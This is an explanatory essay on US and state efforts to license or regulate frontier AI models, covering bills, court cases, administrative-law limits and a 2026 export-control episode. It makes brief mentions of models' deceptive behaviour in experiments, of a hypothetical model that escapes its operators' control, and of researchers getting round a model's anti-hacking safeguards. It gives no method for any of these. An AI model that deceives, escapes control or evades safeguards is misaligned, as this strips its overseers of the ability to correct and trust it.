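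The history is also in tension with Robinson's claim that "the time for trial and error is over". Aviation became safe largely through trial and error, as the regulator wrote a new rule after each crash. An AI regulator could learn the same way from break-ins and smaller accidents if companies had to report them and outsiders could investigate. It would also have to keep changing its requirements, and such changes made American reactors very expensive to finish. An AI developer could adapt more cheaply than a utility with a half-built power station, because the developer's next model is only months away.

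## Why did AI bills turn from permission to disclosure and liability after 2023?

Congress began discussing AI licences less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal came from OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him asking for "licensing and testing requirements for development and release". In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he left open the option of registration instead of licensing. He gave no figure for the capability threshold.

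Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But they could support an agency without agreeing on what it should license. Over the next year and a half, different people proposed licences for data centres, companies, training runs and finished models.

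Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, asked a House committee for much less that June. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) wanted companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10^26 operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He also called for risk assessments before training and safety tests before release, but he didn't ask for an official to approve the results. His most drastic suggestion was research into controls built into chips to prevent anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

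Matheny went further in a newspaper article in August. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) reports that he thought a federal regulator could "track and license large concentrations of AI chips" because so few buyers could afford them. The licence would cover the hardware rather than a particular model.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework on 8 September 2023 that would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) makes the licence conditional on company programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. A company would therefore need permission to develop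 such models, but it is unclear whether officials would also have to approve each one. The framework would also have let people sue AI companies for harm, so liability was part of the plan from the start. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but the two senators had introduced no licensing bill by then.

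In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, explained how licences at every stage might fit together. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith wanted both of OpenAI's licences to depend on rigorous tests for dangerous abilities, though he acknowledged that the science of testing was "very much in its infancy".

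President Biden had meanwhile decided to require reports rather than permits. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of powerful models tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their security and who held the model weights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* sets out these duties. *Certified Safe* noted in August 2024 that no existing model was large enough to trigger them.

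The most complete licensing text came from outside Congress, and no member introduced it. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised. Developers of the more worrying systems would need a permit from a new federal agency before training or releasing them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of technology, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career.

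That same month, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring a licence to release a model but not to train one. Developers would only have to notify officials before a training run above 10^26 operations. Before release, officials would check the model's safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and the result would determine how widely the developer could share it. The developer could release a low-risk model with open weights but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers. This is more flexible than most drug approvals, and it answers part of Howard's complaint that a regulator could never approve the release of weights.

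On 19 December 2024, Romney and his allies introduced the proposal as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have given a new office in the Commerce Department the power to block the release of frontier models that lacked adequate safeguards. That Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing a strict law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", which Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Critics objected that computation gets cheaper every year, so the bill would eventually cover ordinary models. Wiener then limited it to models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million.

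In the early drafts, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous abilities in the model. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. If it couldn't, it could still train the model, but it had to protect the weights, write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and certify its compliance every year. The Division would review these certificates, publish findings and write guidance, but it had no power to approve or refuse a model. A developer that had filed its certificate could proceed without waiting for a reply.

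In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if the state mostly punished companies after harm instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. It also wanted him to drop the Division. Wiener accepted much of this in August:

- He removed the Division, leaving a small state board to help update the thresholds.
- He replaced perjury with civil penalties for false statements.
- He required developers to take "reasonable care", the familiar standard of negligence law, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety.
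- He let the Attorney General seek penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a company earlier.

The final bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but let them judge that risk themselves. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days after release.

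No version of the bill required a licence, but opponents often argued as if one did. They included Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several California Democrats in Congress. Some of their fears made sense even after the amendments. The rule against unreasonably risky releases applied before anyone had been hurt, and nobody knew which tests would satisfy a judge. A cautious company might have sought the Attorney General's private approval before each release, which would have been in effect a licensing system. Developers of open-weight models had more to fear, because a duty to take care against misuse by strangers might have deterred release as effectively as a refused permit.

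Still, a company willing to defend its judgment could have released its model, and the state would have had to persuade a court to stop it. Many attacks on the bill also concerned the perjury clause and the Division, both of which Wiener had removed before the legislature voted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not object that it licensed models or restricted speech. He said California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. The day before the veto, he had signed AB 2013, which requires developers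 to publish summaries of their training data.

### What the later laws require

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote SB 53, a new bill along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The table compares SB 53 with the bill Newsom vetoed and with the laws of New York and the European Union. None of the four requires developers to wait for official approval.

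| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Highest ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100m in training computation | Write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an auditor, withhold unreasonably risky models | 10% of the cost of the training computation; 30% for repeat violations |
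| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500m a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Much the same companies | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document every model; test the largest, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

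SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety standard. The state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but not because that framework was too weak. The law requires no outside audit and no means of shutting a model down, and it doesn't stop a company that has made the required disclosures from releasing a dangerous model. It also gives victims no new right to compensation. It does go further than a release licence would in requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Helen Toner saw internal use as a gap in controls on release.

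New York's legislators wanted something closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, finished in March 2026, dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties and brought most of the text into line with California's. They also require large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois SB 315, from 2026, also regulates frontier developers without requiring a permit.

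The EU AI Act is the strictest of these laws in force. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model passes, or is going to pass, 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It can release the model without waiting for a reply, but the Commission may demand information, test the model and, if the risk is serious, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. European officials therefore have to act to keep a model off the market, as American officials would have under SB 1047, but they can issue the order themselves instead of asking a court for one.

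Liability made less progress than disclosure. SB 1047 tried to make developers careful through the threat of lawsuits, and neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act replaced that threat. In the main federal attempt, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, Durbin and Hawley proposed letting people sue over AI systems much as they sue over defective products. For now, most people who say AI has injured them rely on older law, as Megan Garcia did.

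Against this trend, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers would have to give the department their code, training data and weights on request, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

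The bill was much tougher than the state laws, but it set no standard that a model had to meet. On a plain reading, a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly in the tests, so the bill mandated testing rather than licensing. But if the department decided that taking part meant waiting for its tests to finish, it could delay a model's release by working slowly. The bill also required the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, which could have included licences. In 2026, members of Congress proposed further powers over dangerous models.

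### Explaining the turn

Comparing the outlines of 2023 with the statutes of 2025 exaggerates the change, because senators could publish an outline without having the votes to pass it. Neither house of Congress ever voted on a licensing bill. But SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both became milder during the legislative process, and the record shows who asked for the changes.

The clearest evidence is of industry lobbying. Wiener's August amendments followed Anthropic's letter closely, and New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act after technology companies campaigned against it. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that then campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Altman's position had changed by then. In May 2025 he told senators that the country needed "sensible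 regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). When Senator Ted Cruz asked about adopting a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous. Neither man mentioned that the European law lets a company release a general-purpose model without approval.

Supporters of open-source software objected to SB 1047's shutdown duty because a developer can't shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so Wiener limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. NTIA, a federal agency, gave them some support in July 2024 when it recommended monitoring open-weight models for danger instead of restricting them immediately. This opposition helps to explain why legislators avoided a release licence, but not why they also dropped the audits and the threat of liability for companies that keep their weights private.

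The shift to disclosure and liability began before the change of administration. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025, had already relied on reporting, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 while Biden was still president. Trump's return mattered more in Congress, where it removed any realistic chance of a federal licence. It did not stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House voted to bar them from doing so for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

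Competition with China became a stronger argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Opponents of licensing could now say that the United States might lose its lead if its companies were delayed by a few months. Matheny had used the same rivalry in 2023 to argue for regulation. He warned that a major AI accident could destroy the American lead, just as nuclear accidents had set back public acceptance of nuclear power. He also argued that safety standards had helped American aircraft and medicines sell.

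Little evidence suggests that constitutional risk drove the change. Newsom did not raise it in his veto message, and no court had ruled on a licence for AI models. Lawyers may have privately steered legislators away from permits, but in their public letters the companies focused on innovation, open models and the case for federal rather than state rules.

Doubts about safety tests provide the best argument for disclosure, whether or not they changed many votes. *Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but urges governments and companies to improve their tests first. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of regulation for now may be to help officials and the public find out how large the risks are. Experts disagree, for example, about whether models' deceptive behaviour in experiments predicts how they will behave elsewhere. A disclosure law helps to produce the knowledge that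 a licensing agency would need from its first day. Weak tests are a reason to delay licensing, but they don't explain why legislators also removed outside audits, which could have helped to improve the tests.

### Disclosure laws in court

Disclosure laws raise First Amendment problems too, because the amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Elon Musk's xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

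AB 2013 requires a public summary covering twelve topics. They include where the training data came from, whether the developer bought it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether other AI systems generated some of it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). In its complaint, xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

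The outcome depends heavily on which test the courts choose. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three. Courts start with strict scrutiny when a law tells someone what to say. If the required statement counts as commercial speech, a court may apply the intermediate test from the *Central Hudson* case, which requires that the government have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance it without going further than necessary. The mildest test, from *Zauderer*, allows the government to compel disclosure of uncontroversial facts that are reasonably related to a substantial interest, provided the duty isn't unduly burdensome.

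Courts used to apply the mildest test to most factual disclosures by businesses. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion, because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since tried to extend that ruling to other disclosures. The Ninth Circuit still upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, but courts have struck down warnings about two suspected causes of cancer because scientists disagreed about the risk. Two other Ninth Circuit decisions are a bigger concern for AI safety laws. In 2024 the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handled subjects like hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children.

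On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare AI models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to change its models' opinions by exposing bias in the data. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this, and noted that the language about bias came from a trade union federation that had backed the bill. But he applied the intermediate test rather than the mildest one, and said it was too early to know whether the law required more than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

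The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, had urged the judges to use a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

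A victory for California on training data would not necessarily protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products rather than judgments on contested questions. The source of a dataset is a fact, and a company's existing safety policy is close to one. The judges who blocked the social media law suggested that a state could require companies to publish policies they already had. But assessing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe requires judgment, as did the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked. California could reply that those reports required companies to judge other people's speech, whereas SB 53 requires them to assess the dangers of their own product. If the courts rejected that argument, the state would lose the risk reports, the part of the law most likely to show whether anything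 stronger is necessary.

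## Could an expert licensing agency survive current US administrative law?

If Congress decided that disclosure was not enough and required licences, it would have to leave most of the work to an agency. It could write a threshold such as 10^26 operations into a statute, but it couldn't keep rewriting a list of safety tests for models that change every few months. Smith, in his article on licensing frontier development, thought speed might be the agency's most important quality. He saw no obvious department to put it in. The Commerce Department ran export controls and was setting up an institute to test AI models, and the Energy Department had powerful computers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. But most people who understood machine learning worked in companies and universities.

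Since Smith wrote in January 2024, the Supreme Court has decided five cases that would affect his agency. Suppose Congress creates an AI Commission, requires every "frontier model" to have a license from it, and tells it to refuse any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". Opponents would object in principle that unelected experts should not hold such power. They would also predict that judges would strike down the Commission's rules, or that the rules would arrive too late to matter.

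### Who decides what the words mean?

For forty years, *Chevron* deference would have given the Commission a big advantage in any dispute over what "frontier model" means. Under this doctrine, named after a 1984 case about air pollution, a court first asked whether Congress had settled the exact question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judges preferred another. In the original case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as a single "stationary source". The Supreme Court upheld this reading, although the agency had changed its position over the years. The theory was that when Congress left a gap in a statute, it meant the agency to fill it.

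In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has one best meaning and that judges must find it for themselves. They may learn from an agency's view, especially if it is thorough and consistent, but they don't have to follow it. Deference is perhaps least appropriate, he wrote, when the dispute is about the scope of the agency's own power. A dispute over the meaning of "frontier model" would be about the Commission's power, because the definition determines who needs its permission.

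*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for an agency to reinterpret an old statutory term as technology changes. *Chevron* let agencies revise their readings, but Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is "fixed at the time of enactment". If a court decided in 2028 what Congress had meant by "frontier model", the Commission could not adopt a different meaning in 2030 to account for improved models.

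Congress can still give an agency that flexibility if it does so openly, because the opinion accepts that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency discretion. Congress can expressly tell an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable". One of the opinion's examples is a nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI statute could copy that wording. A court would then check that the AI Commission had stayed within the limits Congress set and had given good reasons for its definition.

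According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024), courts must also still defer substantially to an agency's fact-finding and to many of its discretionary decisions. Whether a model gave testers working instructions for an attack is a question of fact, but the legal meaning of "frontier model" is not. Judges often examine the facts more closely in free-speech cases, so the Commission might get less deference if a court treated releasing a model as expression. *Loper Bright* also left unresolved how strictly courts will police express delegations, according to Mulvey and Pepson's *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026). Mulvey was one of the lawyers for the fishing companies.

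### Could Washington use laws it already has?

An administration might try to save time by licensing frontier models under existing statutes. The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The EPA had relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, but the Court found those words too vague to let an agency restructure the energy market.

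Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law clearly authorizes an agency to license frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. The drug and aviation agencies can regulate AI in a medical device or an aircraft, but not a general-purpose model. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports from developers, lets the President put government orders first and collect information. A court that read the Act broadly might let him make cloud companies report large training runs. But Congress passed the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that it lets him keep a product from the public. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it, so no judge has ruled on their reading.

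A Supreme Court ruling on tariffs in February 2026 made it riskier to rely on old emergency laws. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets a President "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine and said it has no exception for emergencies. SCOTUSblog (2026) reports that Roberts also suggested courts should be sceptical when a President cites an alleged emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress. The three liberal justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so no majority endorsed the statement about emergencies. An administration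 that stretched an old law to cover AI would still have to answer both arguments.

The President may still be able to use the 1977 law against some AI models despite the tariff ruling. Tariffs are taxes, and the justices stressed that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. The 1977 law expressly mentions licences and lets the President block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so he could probably use it against a Chinese company's model. He would have much more trouble stopping an American company from releasing its own model at home, unless a court accepted that a few foreign shareholders were enough. Export-control law is a separate case because Congress wrote licensing into it.

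A new statute would solve most of this problem by giving the clear permission that the major questions doctrine requires. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing raises a major question, but that is a reason to pass a law and doesn't suggest the law would fail. The doctrine would still limit the Commission afterwards. If Congress told it to license frontier models and it began to license chips too, a court would probably stop it.

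### How much power can Congress hand over?

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give an agency the power to legislate and must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's article on the latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the payments that the FCC collects from telephone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, schools and others. Congress had not set a rate or a ceiling, and critics called the scheme an unlawful tax written by an agency. The FCC had made the decisions itself and used a private company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’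 Research*. An AI agency would need outside advice even more, since the experts mostly work in industry. It could take test results from private auditors, but it would be legally safer for its own officials to decide whether to grant the licence.

Justice Kavanaugh, quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, wrote that how much discretion an agency may have depends on how much power Congress has given it. Authority to keep any frontier model off the market is a great deal of power, so Congress should explain what that power is for. Even so, a court would probably not strike down a statute for saying "unreasonable risk", since older safety laws use the same phrase. It would be more likely to read the phrase narrowly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* points out that Justice Kagan's majority opinion cited *Loper Bright* when it read the FCC's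 powers narrowly.

Even if courts uphold an agency's statute, they can still strike down its rules. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products under a law against "unreasonable risk". Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder controls would fail. Asbestos was already known to kill people, and an AI regulator would have to justify its rules with much less evidence.

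### Two ways to define a covered model

A worked example shows how much depends on the drafting. Neither of these clauses comes from a real bill.

- **Vague:** "A covered model is any advanced AI model that may pose an unreasonable risk to the public."
- **Precise:** "A covered model is a general-purpose AI model that (a) was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or (b) can substantially help a user to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, as measured by tests that the Commission shall define by regulation. The Commission may move the figure in (a) to any level between 10^25 and 10^27 if it finds that the current figure no longer identifies such models."

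A company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. The Commission says the model needs a licence, and the company sues.

Under the vague clause, judges would have to decide what Congress meant by "advanced". The company would argue that the word covers only the few largest models, and the Commission would argue that it refers to ability. The court would choose the better reading without deferring to the Commission. It would also worry that officials could demand a licence for a homework helper, because almost any model "may" pose some risk. That would give the court reason to suspect that the clause raises a major question, and to choose the narrower reading. If the company won, the Commission could not cover the model by rewriting its regulations and would have to ask Congress for a new law. The clause also gives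 officials the kind of open-ended discretion that cases on permits, such as *Lakewood*, forbid when speech is involved.

Under the precise clause, the model is below the figure in (a), so the case depends on (b). Congress has told the Commission to define the tests, much as it told the nuclear regulator to define a safety hazard. The court would ask whether the tests measure help with an attack, whether the Commission explained its choice, and whether the evidence shows that the model passed the mark. The Commission would have a good chance on all three if it had done the work. But if it tried to lower the figure in (a) to 5 × 10^24, it would lose quickly, because Congress set the minimum at 10^25.

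The precise clause leaves out dangers Congress did not foresee. A model that was unusually good at escaping its operators' control might fall below the figure and meet neither test in (b), so nobody would need a licence to release it. Congress could add "or any danger of similar severity", but judges usually read such a phrase in light of the items before it. Congress may have to accept an incomplete list and amend it later if it wants the law to survive in court.

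### How long would it take?

Even with a clear statute, the Commission would have to issue its tests as regulations. By Mark and Scher's count, the usual steps can take 210 to 240 days: up to 90 for the White House to review a significant proposal, 30 to 60 for public comment, and up to 90 more for the White House to review the final version. That excludes the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments, and a complicated rule may need a comment period of 180 days.

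The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. Some of those steps can happen during the rulemaking. The Act would probably apply to a frontier licence even though few American firms would need one, because federal regulations assume that any questions in a general rule reach at least ten people.

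These delays are the strongest practical objection to an AI agency, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt it from all three procedures. The law already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs and for cases where an agency has "good cause" to act at once. In 2004 an appeals court let the aviation authorities skip public comment on a rule that took licences away from pilots they considered security risks. But a judge later ruled against the federal mask requirement on public transport, partly because health officials had skipped the same step.

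Public comments slow an agency down, but they can also help its rules survive in court. Courts can overturn a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence, and comments help officials find what they have missed. A rule issued without them would take less time but might be easier to challenge. The delays also affect individual models less than Mark and Scher suggest. The law treats a decision on one application as an order rather than a regulation, so the Commission could apply existing tests to a new model and would need a new regulation only when those tests became useless.

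### Hearings and fines

Due process is a smaller obstacle. The Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property, and a licence can count as property once someone holds it. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company could demand a hearing before it lost a licence, but would have a much weaker claim to a hearing when first applying. They compare a new applicant to a professor on a one-year contract, who had no right to a second year. In an emergency the government can hold the hearing after it acts, as when it seizes diseased food.

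They recommend licences that expire unless the developer renews them, so that no company acquires a permanent right. This would help less than they expect, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a company that applies for renewal in time can usually keep operating until the agency decides. Their analysis is also more tentative than its firm conclusions suggest. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the research group that published the analysis describes it as a starting point on a subject outside the group's expertise.

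The right to a jury limits how the Commission could punish companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used one of its own judges to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, because the SEC was seeking a penalty for conduct much like the fraud that ordinary courts had always tried. If the Commission wanted to fine an AI company $50 million for lying about its test results, it would probably have to sue in federal court.

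It is harder to predict whether the Commission could itself fine a developer for releasing a model without a licence. The duty to hold a licence would be new, and in 1977 the Court let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace-safety rules. A cautious Congress would send all large fines to court anyway. *Jarkesy* would hardly affect the Commission's main power, since refusing a licence is not a fine.

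### An expert agency under presidential control

Supporters of an expert commission often want its members to serve fixed terms, so that a President can't dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. That protection has probably been impossible since June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. By six votes to three, the Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although he had given none of the reasons the law allowed. It also overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners. The majority held that issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies are all executive power, so the President must be able to remove the people who do these things. An AI commission would at least issue binding rules, and licensing would almost certainly count as executive power too.

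The Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate decision the same day. But it relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), which a new AI agency would lack. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that the ruling would disrupt agencies Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Roberts answered that freeing officials from presidential oversight does not lead to a "promised land of technocratic governance" and often just makes them more dependent on Congress.

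The ruling partly answers the objection that unelected experts would decide which technology people may have, because a President whom voters can remove would now be responsible for the Commission's decisions. But the ruling makes the James Madison Institute's warning more serious, since a President could dismiss a commissioner who refused to delay a critic's model. Expertise can survive under a President's control, as it has at the FDA, whose head has never had a protected term. The FDA's expertise depends on published standards, career scientists and the political damage from overruling them, and a new agency would start with none of these.

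The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a President's influence without protecting officials from dismissal, for example by requiring a quorum or more than a bare majority for agency decisions. In a licensing system, such rules could block approvals. Suppose four of five commissioners must agree to approve a model. If the President dismisses two, the other three can't license anyone. If the law instead requires four votes to refuse a model, and approves it automatically if the agency doesn't refuse it in time, the same dismissals leave the agency unable to stop a dangerous one. The second arrangement gives a President less power to punish a company, but it weakens the safety check.

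A clear statute answers part of the objection of principle. Under the precise clause, elected members of Congress choose which dangers matter, and the experts mainly work out whether a model poses them. A short deadline would also limit how long officials could hold up a company they disliked. But officials who have only thirty days to write a refusal may not gather enough evidence to satisfy a judge, so a very short deadline would also favour the applicant in court.

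Congress could also make the Commission's powers expire every few years unless it voted to renew them. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that a President would probably veto any law that reduced his control over an agency's powers, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to take them back. An expiry date would end the powers without a new law. But supporters of licensing have good reason to worry that Congress would let the powers lapse while the risks remained. In July 2023 it failed to renew a programme that made chemical plants guard dangerous materials against terrorists, and federal inspectors lost the authority to enforce it.

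## What happened when Washington restricted model releases in 2026 without a licensing law?

Congress had not created an AI licensing agency by the summer of 2026, but the Commerce Department already licensed exports. On 12 June it used that power in a way that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any intention to license AI.

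Both actions followed the announcement in April of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of the President's order would have made government vetting mandatory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft Trump rejected in May gave officials up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

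### The order of 2 June

Trump settled on 30 days. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computers and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the benchmark's threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

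The 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with those partners, not before its public release. The order set no limit on how long the partners could have exclusive access.

Under section 3(c), "this section" does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer prevented officials from citing section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it did not forbid them to use any licensing power they already had. Section 5 preserved every agency's legal authority and stated that nobody could sue the government for breaking the order.

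### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

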